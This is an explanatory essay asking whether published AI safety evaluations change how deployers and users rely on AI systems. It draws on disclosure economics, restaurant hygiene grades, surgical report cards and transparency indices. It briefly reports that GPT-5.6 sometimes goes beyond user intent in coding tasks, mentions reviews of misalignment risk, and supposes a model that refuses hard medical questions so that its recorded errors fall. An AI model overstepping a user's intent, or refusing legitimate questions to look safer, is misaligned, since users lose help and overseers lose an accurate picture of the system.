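# Do published AI safety evaluations change how deployers and users rely on AI?

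## What is published, and what would count as a change in reliance

AI developers test their systems for errors, bias, dangerous abilities and behaviour that nobody asked for. These tests are called safety evaluations, and developers, auditors, nonprofits and governments often publish the results. Laws now require some of this publication, and companies do the rest by choice. Supporters argue that people who know where a system fails can choose a better one or use the same one more carefully. Others think publication mainly helps the publisher's reputation. Deciding between these views requires evidence on whether publication changes what deployers and users do. Deployers are organisations that use an AI system in their own work or product, such as a hospital or a bank, and users are the people who work directly with the system's output.

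### Five forms of disclosure

A model card is a document in which a model's developer states its intended uses, test results and known limits. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which they presented at a conference in January 2019. Each card was to be one or two pages long and give separate results for groups that differ in age, sex or skin type, because errors in commercial face recognition were discovered only after the products were in use. The intended readers include machine-learning practitioners, policymakers, organisations deciding whether to adopt a system and individuals affected by its decisions.

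Current cards have a narrower readership. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), the card for one of the company's cheaper models, is largely a table comparing its prices and benchmark scores with those of other models. Readers have to go to the previous version's card for the training data, acceptable uses and most of the known limitations. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) names developers as its intended readers. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) repeats a concern that such documents suit practitioners and regulators better than the people who receive a model's output.

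System cards are longer reports that developers publish with major models, describing safety tests, the risks they found and the safeguards they added. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the concept, on the grounds that risk arises in the whole system, from data to finished product, and not only in the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, published on 9 July 2026, covers a family of three models. Its subjects include cyberattacks, biological risk, health advice and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules). OpenAI also reports that in coding tasks GPT-5.6 is more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, though the rates remain low. Much of this will be more useful to a security specialist than to a school choosing a chatbot.

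Labels and seals sum up a whole assessment for non-experts in a short graphic or phrase. Common Sense Media (2025), an American nonprofit that advises families, rated ChatGPT "High Risk" for teenagers and OpenAI's video generator Sora an "Unacceptable Risk". Its *AI Toys* (2026) gave a whole class of products the "Unacceptable Risk" rating. Common Sense Media writes its ratings for parents and presents them as a way for families to keep up with a fast-moving industry.

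An uncertainty display is a cue shown with a single output that indicates how likely that output is to be right. A well-known example comes from AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold gives each part of a predicted structure a confidence score from 0 to 100, and its public database shows the scores as colours, from dark blue for very high confidence to orange for very low. The model calculates the scores, the database's designers decide how to show them, and a biologist reads them when looking at a particular protein. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that computing reliable uncertainty for language models, such as those behind chatbots, raises problems that older predictive systems did not have.

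Audit disclosure means publishing an assessment that someone other than the developer made or that the law requires. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for severe risks, published two reviews of the August 2026 risk report from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) uses only the company's internal version of the report. For *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), Anthropic shared extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Regulators, researchers and large customers are the likely readers of such reviews.

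### Three outcomes, and the chain that leads to them

A disclosure could change which system people buy, how far they follow its output, or how closely they supervise it. The first is procurement, and Mitchell and colleagues wrote that cards could inform an organisation's decision to adopt a technology. The second is reliance, which begins once the system is in use. Common Sense Media tries to influence reliance for particular tasks when it calls ChatGPT valuable for learning and recommends that teenagers not use it for emotional support. The third is oversight, and OpenAI's finding about GPT-5.6 going beyond the user's intent bears mostly on this. A firm might respond by keeping the model but requiring a person's approval before it deletes a file.

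These outcomes can change independently, or in opposite directions. One bank might read a poor test result, buy the system anyway and assign a second employee to check its work. Another might choose the safer of two systems because of its card, stop checking its work and miss more errors than before. An effect on purchases therefore doesn't show whether checking or undetected errors changed.

Getting from a test result to any of these outcomes takes several steps. Someone has to publish the result, and the deployer or user then has to see it, understand it, believe it and act on it. A disclosure can fail at each point:

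- **Seen.** Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 ran to more than 200 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. Most people who learn anything from a document of that size probably do so second-hand, through commentaries like this one.
- **Understood.** Google DeepMind gives the automated safety results for Gemini 3.6 Flash as changes from the previous model, for instance 1.35 percentage points lower on a test of text safety, where lower is better. A reader can tell that the new model did better, but not how often either model fails.
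- **Believed.** Anthropic had the right to veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues and to redact any part of it. They report that it redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change. A sceptic may still discount a review that its subject could have stopped, and may dismiss a developer's own card as signalling, meaning publication for the sake of how the company looks.
- **Acted on.** A clerk may read a warning, believe it, and have no other tool and an hour left to finish the job.

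The losses at each step multiply. If half of a product's deployers saw a disclosure, half of those understood it, half of those believed it, and half of those changed something, only one deployer in sixteen would have changed anything, even though no single step lost more than half.

Each kind of evidence tests only some of these links. Researchers who analyse the documents learn only about publication. In a typical experiment, researchers show participants the disclosure, so they can study understanding, belief and action, but not whether anyone would have come across it unprompted. Surveys and interviews cover the middle of the chain through self-reports, which can include what people intend to do but do not show whether they do it. Histories of audits record what a company or regulator did afterwards, but those actions usually have several possible causes.

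Field data records people's real choices but not their reasons. For example, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, added detailed model cards to 42 popular models on Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, and compared their weekly downloads with those of similar models. Downloading is a kind of procurement, but the counts cannot show whether downloaders understood a model's card or how much they trusted its output afterwards.

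### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines it as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. Reliance is the behaviour of following an AI system's output or handing a task to it. A nurse may have little trust in a triage program but follow it because the hospital requires it, while a colleague who trusts the program may still check every recommendation. Ibrahim and colleagues list saving time and reducing workload among the influences on reliance other than trust.

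In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of people making decisions with AI advice and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on a system appropriately. If readers of a system card say in a questionnaire that they trust the model less, that is weak evidence that they will follow it less, and weaker evidence that they will follow it less in the cases where they should.

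Over-reliance means following the system when it is wrong. In an example from Ibrahim and colleagues, a programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole over-relies even if she had the expertise to catch it. Under-reliance means rejecting the system when it is right. It gets less attention in safety discussions, perhaps because incident reports rarely include correct answers that someone rejected.

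Calibration is how closely a person's trust in a system, or reliance on it, matches how good the system is. If a system is right 80% of the time and a person believes that it is, their trust is well calibrated, but they may not know which answers are wrong. Raees and Papangelis therefore use a stricter standard for appropriate reliance, under which a person must tell correct advice from incorrect advice in each case and act accordingly.

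### One hundred answers

Suppose a system gives 100 yes-or-no answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. A user follows 76 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong yes-or-no answer leaves the right one, so the user makes 76 + 5 = 81 correct decisions. The user then reads a warning about the system's errors. On another 100 answers with the same mix, the user follows 60 of the right ones and 11 of the wrong ones, and makes 60 + 9 = 69 correct decisions.

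| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Follows, of 80 right answers | 76 | 60 |
| Follows, of 20 wrong answers | 15 | 11 |
| Over-reliance | 75% | 55% |
| Under-reliance | 5% | 25% |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 81 | 69 |

The warning prevented four mistakes and caused sixteen. The user became more sceptical but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The rate of following fell by twenty percentage points for both, and there were four times as many right answers as wrong ones. A researcher who measured only over-reliance would miss the sixteen new mistakes and report a large improvement, from 75% to 55%.

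A crude check on calibration, which compares how often the user follows the system with how often the system is right, would also mislead. The system is right on 80 answers in 100. The user followed 91 before the warning and 71 after it, so the gap shrank from 11 to 9 even though the user's decisions got worse.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) offers a more useful measure, comparing people's decisions with what the AI alone, or the person alone, would have achieved. Following every AI answer here gives 80 correct decisions. The user made 81 before the warning and 69 after it. If the user could have got 70 right without help, then after the warning the user and the AI together did worse than either would have done alone.

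The same warning would have been worthwhile if following a wrong answer did more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one, because the four mistakes it prevented would then outweigh the sixteen it caused. It would also have helped with a less accurate system. If the system were right only 40 times in 100 and users followed it at the same rates, the warning would have raised correct decisions from 53 to 57. A general warning therefore prevents fewer mistakes and causes more as systems get better. If users look the matter up elsewhere after rejecting an answer, they may recover most of the sixteen, though this takes time, and the warning will then have improved oversight.

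The counts also don't show what the user would have answered without the system. Some of the 76 right answers may have matched an opinion the user already held, in which case following them was agreement rather than reliance. To separate the two, 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had participants decide first, then see the AI's advice, and then revise if they wished. People at work rarely write down an answer before they consult a system, so field data seldom allows the same check.

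A study that finds only that people relied less has therefore not shown that a disclosure helped. If the warning had reduced the number of wrong answers the user followed from 15 to 11, and the user had still followed the same 76 right ones, the user would have made 85 correct decisions.

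## What economic theory and older disclosure rules predict

In 1970 George Akerlof described a problem that arises when sellers know more than buyers. His example was used cars, some of which are "lemons", American slang for cars with hidden defects. The seller knows whether a car is a lemon and the buyer doesn't, so the buyer offers a price that allows for the risk. At that price the owners of good cars may prefer to keep them. Lemons then make up a larger share of the cars on sale, and buyers offer even less.

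The same could happen with AI. Suppose half of all developers are careful, and a hospital would pay $100,000 a year for a careful developer's system and $40,000 for a careless one's. If the hospital can't tell them apart, it will offer about $70,000. A careful developer whose costs, including safety work, are $80,000 must then leave the market or cut that work. Once hospitals realise this, they will offer only $40,000. A sale at $90,000 would have benefited both the hospital and the careful developer, but the developer can't prove that it is careful.

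### Why good sellers should disclose voluntarily

Credible test results would solve the problem. Around 1980 several economists, among them Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, argued that sellers would publish such results even if no law required it, an argument economists call "unraveling". If five developers' systems score 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 on a safety test and nobody publishes, buyers assume each system scored the average of 70, so the developers with 90 and 80 gain by publishing. Buyers can then work out that the unpublished scores average 60, so the developer with 70 publishes too. That leaves an average of 55, so the developer with 60 publishes. Only the developer with 50 doesn't publish, and buyers can infer that its system scored lowest.

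If this argument were right, disclosure laws would change little, and a buyer could treat every missing result as a bad one. But sellers often stay silent, and the review *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) treats the reasons as a central question. The argument assumes that buyers can verify a result, know the seller has one, agree on what a better result is, and notice when it is missing. Each of these assumptions is harder to meet with AI.

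A buyer can rerun a public benchmark but cannot repeat a test that a developer ran on an unreleased version or with the safeguards switched off. Outside reviewers need the developer's help to check more, as when Anthropic gave METR non-public data.

Buyers also can't be sure that a result exists. The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that if some sellers don't know their own quality, those with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for them. A developer that publishes nothing about, say, how its chatbot treats suicidal users may have found a problem or may never have tested for one.

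A developer that publishes only its most flattering test results can also give a false overall picture, even if every published number is true. If it runs twenty tests, and each has a one-in-ten chance of a flattering result by luck alone, it can expect two flattering results on average. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, describes a hypothetical furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model has a lower lifetime cost. The chart may be accurate, but a wary customer would want to know which other charts the salesman chose not to show.

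Buyers also want different things. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) shows that when products have several attributes, some combinations of customer tastes can lead a firm to withhold information about its quality, whether high or low, even if disclosure is free. AI systems fit this description well. A software company may care most about whether a model deletes files without permission, while a school may care most about what it tells a distressed teenager.

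Even when the other assumptions hold, people may not draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game. A sender with private information could reveal it or say nothing, and a receiver then had to act. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. They also predicted what receivers would do, and on average they were correct. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes. AI buyers rarely get such feedback, since a hospital that chooses one triage program does not find out how the others would have done.

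The policy advice in a VoxEU column on the experiment is to help customers understand what a lack of disclosure means. For AI, one way to do this would be to require developers to fill in a standard form, writing "not tested" or "not published" beside each missing result.

### Costly signals, cheap talk and the buyer's inference

Buyers who can't verify a result may still learn something from a developer's decision to publish it. Michael Spence made the general argument in 1973, with education as his example. If a degree is harder work for less able people, employers can infer ability from it even if the studies taught nothing useful. Such a signal works only if it is harder or more expensive to send for less able candidates, or for developers of worse products.

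Suppose a reputation for care is worth $5 million in sales. If a thorough safety report costs a careful developer $1 million and a careless one $8 million, only the careful one will publish. If both can produce it for $1 million, both will, and buyers learn nothing from the existence of a report. The careless developer's costs might be higher because it has to fix what the tests find, delay a launch or face an outside reviewer who can contradict it. A polished layout and a long list of benchmarks cost both developers about the same, so they don't help buyers tell the two apart. A promise to take safety seriously is what economists call cheap talk, because it costs nothing to make and nobody can check it.

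Most reports probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose 70 of every 100 developers are careful and 90% of those publish, so 63 publish and 7 do not. How much a buyer can learn from a report then depends on how many of the 30 careless developers also publish.

| | Careless developers publish 60% of the time | Careless developers publish 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Careless developers who publish | 18 | 3 |
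| Chance that a developer who publishes is careful | 63 of 81, or 0.78 | 63 of 66, or 0.95 |
| Careless developers who stay silent | 12 | 27 |
| Chance that a silent developer is careful | 7 of 19, or 0.37 | 7 of 34, or 0.21 |

If careless developers publish often, a report raises the buyer's estimate of the probability that a developer is careful only from 0.70 to 0.78. If they rarely publish, a report raises it to 0.95, and silence lowers it to 0.21. The effect of a report depends on the ratio of careful developers' publication rate to careless developers' rate, which is 1.5 in the first case and 9 in the second. A law that made every developer publish would reduce the ratio to 1, so buyers would learn nothing from the fact of publication and would have to rely on the report's contents.

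A buyer's estimate can change without changing its decision. A bank that buys only from developers it thinks have at least a 0.6 chance of being careful would have bought at its earlier estimate of 0.70, and it still buys at 0.78 after reading the report. If the developer had published nothing, the bank's estimate would have fallen to 0.37 and it would not have bought. A researcher who compared the bank's purchases before and after the report would find no effect, even though the developer kept the customer by publishing.

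Reports cannot raise a well-informed buyer's trust in every developer. In the left-hand column, trust rises by about eight points for 81 developers and falls by about 33 for 19, and the average stays at 0.70. If publication raises trust in careful and careless developers alike, buyers were too pessimistic beforehand or are too trusting now.

### Telling information from reputation-building

These arguments suggest what to look for when deciding whether publication informs people or mainly serves the publisher.

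| What to observe | If publication informs | If it mainly builds reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Response to results | People use a system less after a bad result and more after a good one | Any report raises trust, whatever the results |
| Response to silence | Buyers mark down developers that publish nothing | Silence costs a developer little |
| Choice of what to publish | Developers report bad results as fully as good ones | Reports get thinner when results are bad |
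| Where behaviour changes | Mostly on tasks that the results concern | Mostly in opinions of the company |
| Later safety | Harms fall, including those outside the tests | Published scores improve and harms do not |

None of these observations is conclusive alone. A developer may publish an embarrassing result to look honest, and buyers still learn from it. Low use after a bad result could also have another cause, such as a better rival released the same week. Several observations would be more convincing if they supported the same conclusion.

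### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

The best-known test of disclosure comes from Los Angeles County, which had inspected restaurants for years without showing customers the results. In November 1997 a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. Two months later inspectors began issuing grade cards for restaurant windows, with an A for 90 points or more, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Cities within the county could decide whether and when to make posting compulsory, and it was voluntary until they did.

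*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) combined inspection scores from 1996 to 1998 with quarterly revenue from tax records for 13,544 restaurants. Before restaurants had to display hygiene grade cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene. Compulsory cards raised revenue by 5.7% at restaurants graded A and 0.7% at those graded B, and lowered it by 1% at those graded C. Customers responded to the grade, not just to the presence of a card, as one would expect if publication informed them.

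Scores also rose, by an average of 4.4 points where posting was compulsory and 3.25 where it was voluntary. Cleaner kitchens explain only part of the rise. After the cards were introduced, an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90, and Jin and Leslie think the most likely reason is that inspectors overlooked a violation to give a restaurant an A instead of a B.

Where posting was voluntary, diners largely didn't penalize restaurants for withholding their grades. Jin and Leslie found no significant difference in revenue between restaurants with an A, a B, a C or no card. They suggest that because news coverage had stressed the compulsory rule, diners took a missing card to mean that the inspector hadn't come yet. This is Dye's problem in practice, since a B restaurant that posted no card looked the same as one that hadn't been inspected.

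Maricopa County in Arizona later adopted voluntary grades, and Bederson, Jin and colleagues, in *Incomplete Disclosure*, found that restaurants posted a grade online after only 58% of inspections. Restaurants with worse results were generally less likely to post, but among the A restaurants the best posted less often than the weaker ones. A customer who assumed the worst about every restaurant without a posted grade could therefore have avoided some of the cleanest in the county. Bederson and colleagues think the best restaurants were showing that they didn't need to advertise, which economists call countersignalling.

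The Los Angeles study is famous largely for another result, Jin and Leslie's estimate that compulsory cards cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, reproduced the estimate and extended the hospital data from 5 years to 26. They found that a large salmonella outbreak, mostly from contaminated eggs, had struck Southern California just before the original study period, and that illness was already falling when the cards were introduced. In 1998 reported salmonella fell by 20% in Los Angeles County and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, they found much the same apparent effect as in Los Angeles.

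In a reply of the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions had fallen relative to the rest of California. They acknowledged that the fall was clear only relative to the centre and north of the state, and was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might also have improved hygiene in nearby counties. That is hard to believe, because the cards would have had to prevent about as much illness in those counties as in Los Angeles. The end of an egg-borne outbreak is a simpler explanation.

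Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so the case is still good evidence that a published grade can change where people spend their money, though it no longer gives good reason to think the grade keeps them healthier.

Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene*, found that belonging to a chain gave restaurants a reason to stay clean, but that franchised branches tended to free-ride on the chain's reputation. Grade cards improved hygiene even though these incentives already existed. A small company that builds a medical chatbot on a famous developer's model is in a similar position to a franchisee, since customers may credit it with care that only the developer took.

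### Report cards for heart surgery

Hospital report cards show how publication can do harm even when the numbers are accurate. New York began publishing each hospital's death rates for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990, adjusted for how ill the patients were, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states also published figures for individual surgeons. Surgeons can see risks that the adjustment misses, so they can improve their ratings by turning away patients who look likely to die.

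Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this in insurance records of elderly Americans from 1987 to 1994. They compared changes in the two states with changes elsewhere. They also followed everyone who entered hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they later had surgery. Because a heart attack is an emergency, most patients go to a nearby hospital, so hospitals could not easily choose which of these patients to admit.

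After the report cards, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania were healthier than before, relative to those in other states. Their hospital use in the year before surgery, used as a measure of illness, fell by about 4% to 5%, with no such fall among heart-attack patients as a whole. The share of heart-attack patients who had bypass surgery within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from 13.1%, and the whole increase was among healthier patients.

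Sicker patients had more repeat heart attacks, and their readmissions for heart failure rose by roughly two percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. Publication did have some of its intended effects. More of the severely ill heart-attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which probably suited them better. Dranove and colleagues still concluded that the report cards had reduced patients' welfare, at least in the short run. Their data cover at most the first four years, and they acknowledge that longer-run benefits might be large.

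When Dranove and colleagues looked only at bypass patients, they found the opposite result, with deaths within a year falling by about one percentage point, much as in earlier studies. They attribute the fall to the change in who had the operation.

AI developers could produce a similar illusion. A model that refuses difficult medical questions will make fewer recorded medical errors, but the people who asked them will go without an answer or use a worse source. To find out whether publication had helped, a researcher would have to follow everyone with a question, including those the model refused to answer.

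### Privacy labels and the dispute over disclosure

Apple's privacy labels for apps are closer to AI disclosure, because developers supply the information themselves. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested disclosure in a simulated AI market in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*. They mention the labels alongside reputation systems and outside certification, and write that such mechanisms often fail because companies report selectively, readers have too much to take in, or sellers use complexity to hide what matters. This is a general judgement about several mechanisms, not a measurement of how the labels affected downloads. The labels are therefore a useful example of the verification problem but weak evidence on behaviour.

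Two American law professors, Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, have made a much broader case against disclosure, calling it a "spectacular failure" in a passage that Ho and colleagues quote. They argue that people meet far more disclosures than they could read, often lack the knowledge to use them, and may not want to make the decision that lawmakers had in mind. Disclosure requirements accumulate because adding another is politically easy. Ben-Shahar and Schneider could easily make the same criticisms of a system card of more than 200 pages.

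In 2007, Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil argued that disclosure works when it is simple and reaches people as they make a decision they would make anyway. They called this targeted transparency and used the Los Angeles grade cards as their model. Even Ben-Shahar and Schneider once treated the cards as an emblem of simplification, though they later doubted the reported fall in illness.

The failure of the hospital result weakens this answer, but the revenue figures still support its central point, since diners did use the hygiene grades posted in restaurant windows. Placement also seems to matter. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study conducted with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, reports that showing hygiene scores on Yelp cut purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. A special alert for the worst restaurants cut purchase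 intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received one became less likely to receive another. Purchase intentions may not match actual purchases, but the effect on later alerts suggests that owners took the alerts seriously.

Simplicity also has drawbacks. Ho and colleagues summarise Ho's earlier research on New York, which found that scores varied so much between inspectors that they made the grades less reliable. A disclosure that fits well with an existing decision may also have little effect. Ho and colleagues cite research on nursing homes which found that report cards led patients to better-rated homes, but that the effect was minimal.

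Ben-Shahar and Schneider are probably right that long documents do little when users have to seek them out, and Fung, Graham and Weil are probably right that short ones can change decisions if people see them when they are choosing. If so, a system card would have little direct effect on a clerk who uses a chatbot, but might have more on a purchasing department that must compare three products and fill in a form.

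### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Los Angeles sent its own inspectors into every restaurant kitchen with the same checklist, whereas an AI developer usually chooses the tests, runs them and decides how to report them. AI products are also less stable. A deployer may add its own instructions, data and tools to a model, and the developer may replace the model within months, so a published result may describe a product the user has never used.

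The older evidence is about diners and patients choosing whom to buy from. AI users must repeatedly decide whether to accept an answer or check it, often while using a system their employer chose. The older evidence is therefore most useful for understanding procurement, and it shows very little about whether published results help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

Diners all prefer a cleaner kitchen, but the same AI evaluation result can attract some buyers and repel others. If a model does well on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, a regulator may see a danger while a security company sees a reason to subscribe. Publishing the result could therefore increase use of the systems that most worry evaluators, even if every reader understands it.

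A dirty restaurant usually harms the people who eat there, but an AI system may harm someone other than its buyer, such as a job applicant rejected by a biased screening tool or the target of a cyberattack planned with a model's help. A buyer could read and believe the relevant evaluation result and still have no selfish reason to choose differently.

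## What developers publish and what they leave out

Buyers and users can act only on what developers publish. In October 2022, Hugging Face hosted 74,970 models, of which 32,111 (43%) had a model card. Besides running their download experiment, Liang and colleagues analysed all of these cards. They searched each card for keywords, such as "CO2" for environmental impact, to find out which standard sections the developer had filled in.

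| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers usually described how they had trained a model, but rarely how well it worked or where it failed. Among the 100 most downloaded models, about 89% of limitations sections contained a disclaimer, for instance that the model was "not intended for production". This may protect the developer, but it doesn't show users which outputs to doubt. In evaluation sections, developers tended to report one score for a whole test instead of the separate results by age or sex that Mitchell and colleagues had proposed.

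Lack of effort probably explains these gaps better than concealment does. Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, including students and hobbyists who have no sales to protect. About 85% of the environmental sections matched text that model-building software inserts automatically, which suggests developers publish more when it takes no work. The survey predates ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about the companies that now dominate the market.

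Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, gathered about 476,000 words from 22 model and system cards. The system cards averaged 30,700 words, about two hours' reading, whereas the average Hugging Face card in 2022 had 191. Models are still hard to compare despite the extra length, because some cards contain dozens of numerical tests and others only a handful, and two companies that use the same benchmark may give their models different tools or run different parts of the test.

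### Scores without the settings behind them

Developers also rarely publish how they ran a test. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a database of 101,955 published results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They checked whether the record for each combination of model, benchmark and scoring rule included the settings needed to repeat the test. The two basic settings are the "temperature", which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. Repeating a test of an AI agent, which carries out tasks in several steps, also requires details such as the software in which the agent worked.

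Of these combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one setting. Temperature was missing from 93.9% and maximum length from 95.6%, so at least 93% lacked both. Without these settings, a buyer who sees scores of 82 and 79 can't tell whether the first model is better or was allowed longer answers.

For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, developers supplied 0.0% of the basic settings and outsiders supplied 16.6%. The outsiders had no model to sell and still left out five-sixths of them, so habit and poor reporting formats probably explain most of the problem. The database also draws heavily on leaderboards and converted files, so it may lack settings that a developer published in the body of a system card.

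Reuel and colleagues also measured how well the benchmarks are documented, using 28 fields that include a test's purpose and known limitations. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the fields filled. The method may explain part of this shortfall, since only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching descriptive record that could fill many of the fields.

Readers can rarely check one source against another because only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. That party was usually not the developer. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. This is more encouraging than the 98.2% figure suggests, but it applies only to benchmarks that outsiders can run.

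When several organisations reported the same measure for the same model, their scores often differed. Reuel and colleagues found 181 such groups of results, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the scores differed by more than their 5% threshold. The rate was only 7.2% among all pairs with more than one reporting party, so it depends heavily on what one counts. The threshold also doesn't account for chance, which can produce gaps this large on a short test. Even so, a buyer who finds a single score for a model has some reason to treat it as approximate.

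### Companies report abilities more fully than risks

For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 41 across 13 companies, down from 58 in 2024. Some of the drop may be due to changes in the questions, since 55 were new and only nine were unchanged.

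The evidence that companies became less willing to take part is more direct. Stanford CRFM's summary of the results, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that the share of invited companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. One company that declined said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. Some participants also stopped publishing information they had published before. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the energy used to train its model, but it did not do so in 2025.

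Twelve of the 13 companies published results on what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Only IBM gave enough detail for outsiders to repeat its risk tests. Eight listed their safeguards, but only three published tests of how well the safeguards worked. No company adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with the tests, so readers can't rule out that a model was trained on some of the questions.

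Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to incentives, since good results on ability help sell a model, while disclosing a risk could help someone sue the company. They scored models current in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3, so individual companies may have improved or got worse since then.

IBM scored 95 and xAI, the developer of Grok, scored 14, so companies can choose how much to disclose. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, which may ask more questions than consumers do. The five scored members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a conspicuously low rank but gain little from a high one. Unraveling would have pushed their scores much higher, so buyers are probably not suspicious enough when companies withhold information.

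Promises to governments show a similar pattern. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to report publicly on their models' abilities, limitations and safety tests. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided these commitments into 30 criteria and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that companies had met them. The average company met 53% of the criteria. All 16 reported their models' abilities. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but did not meet the criterion for reporting limitations.

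The score is a better guide to what an outsider can verify than to what companies did, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its word. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but they had promised to protect the weights, not to publish how they did it. The promises were also worded so vaguely that the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their judgements.

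Information about what happens after release is also scarce. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed more than 150 documents about 13 organisations. The public now knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. A deployer deciding how closely to supervise a system would probably find figures on harms and incidents more useful.

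### Late and missing cards

A card can also be published too late to help, or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. A Google executive told the news site TechCrunch that the company considered the release experimental and would publish a card when the model became generally available. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model (one of the most advanced).

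Both explanations are reasonable if a card is meant to warn the public about new dangers, but less convincing if it is meant to help deployers, who could use either model from the day of its release. A company building a product on GPT-4.1 needed to know that model's weaknesses as much as it would have needed to know those of a more advanced one.

Some developers published very little for years. According to Campsie and colleagues, Grok 4.6 was the first Grok model to come with extensive documentation. These few cases show that, while publication was voluntary, the developer decided which releases needed a card, but they don't show how often cards are late.

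### What the law now requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires some developers to publish information they could previously withhold. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to McGuireWoods' *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). Another law firm, Steptoe, considers the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models the closest existing equivalent. Those rules began to apply in August 2025.

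| Law | What the developer must provide | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A framework for managing catastrophic risk (large developers) | The public |
| SB 53 | A transparency report when it releases a new or substantially changed model | The public |
| SB 53 | Reports of critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| EU AI Act | A summary of the training data | The public |
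| EU AI Act | Information on the model's abilities and limits | Companies that build the model into their own systems |
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation, including test results | Regulators, on request |
| EU AI Act | Reports of serious incidents (models with "systemic risk") | Regulators |

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, SB 53 also requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes and review it every year. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own rules, which gives the developer a reason to promise little. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) criticizes the law for producing statements of intent rather than verified compliance.

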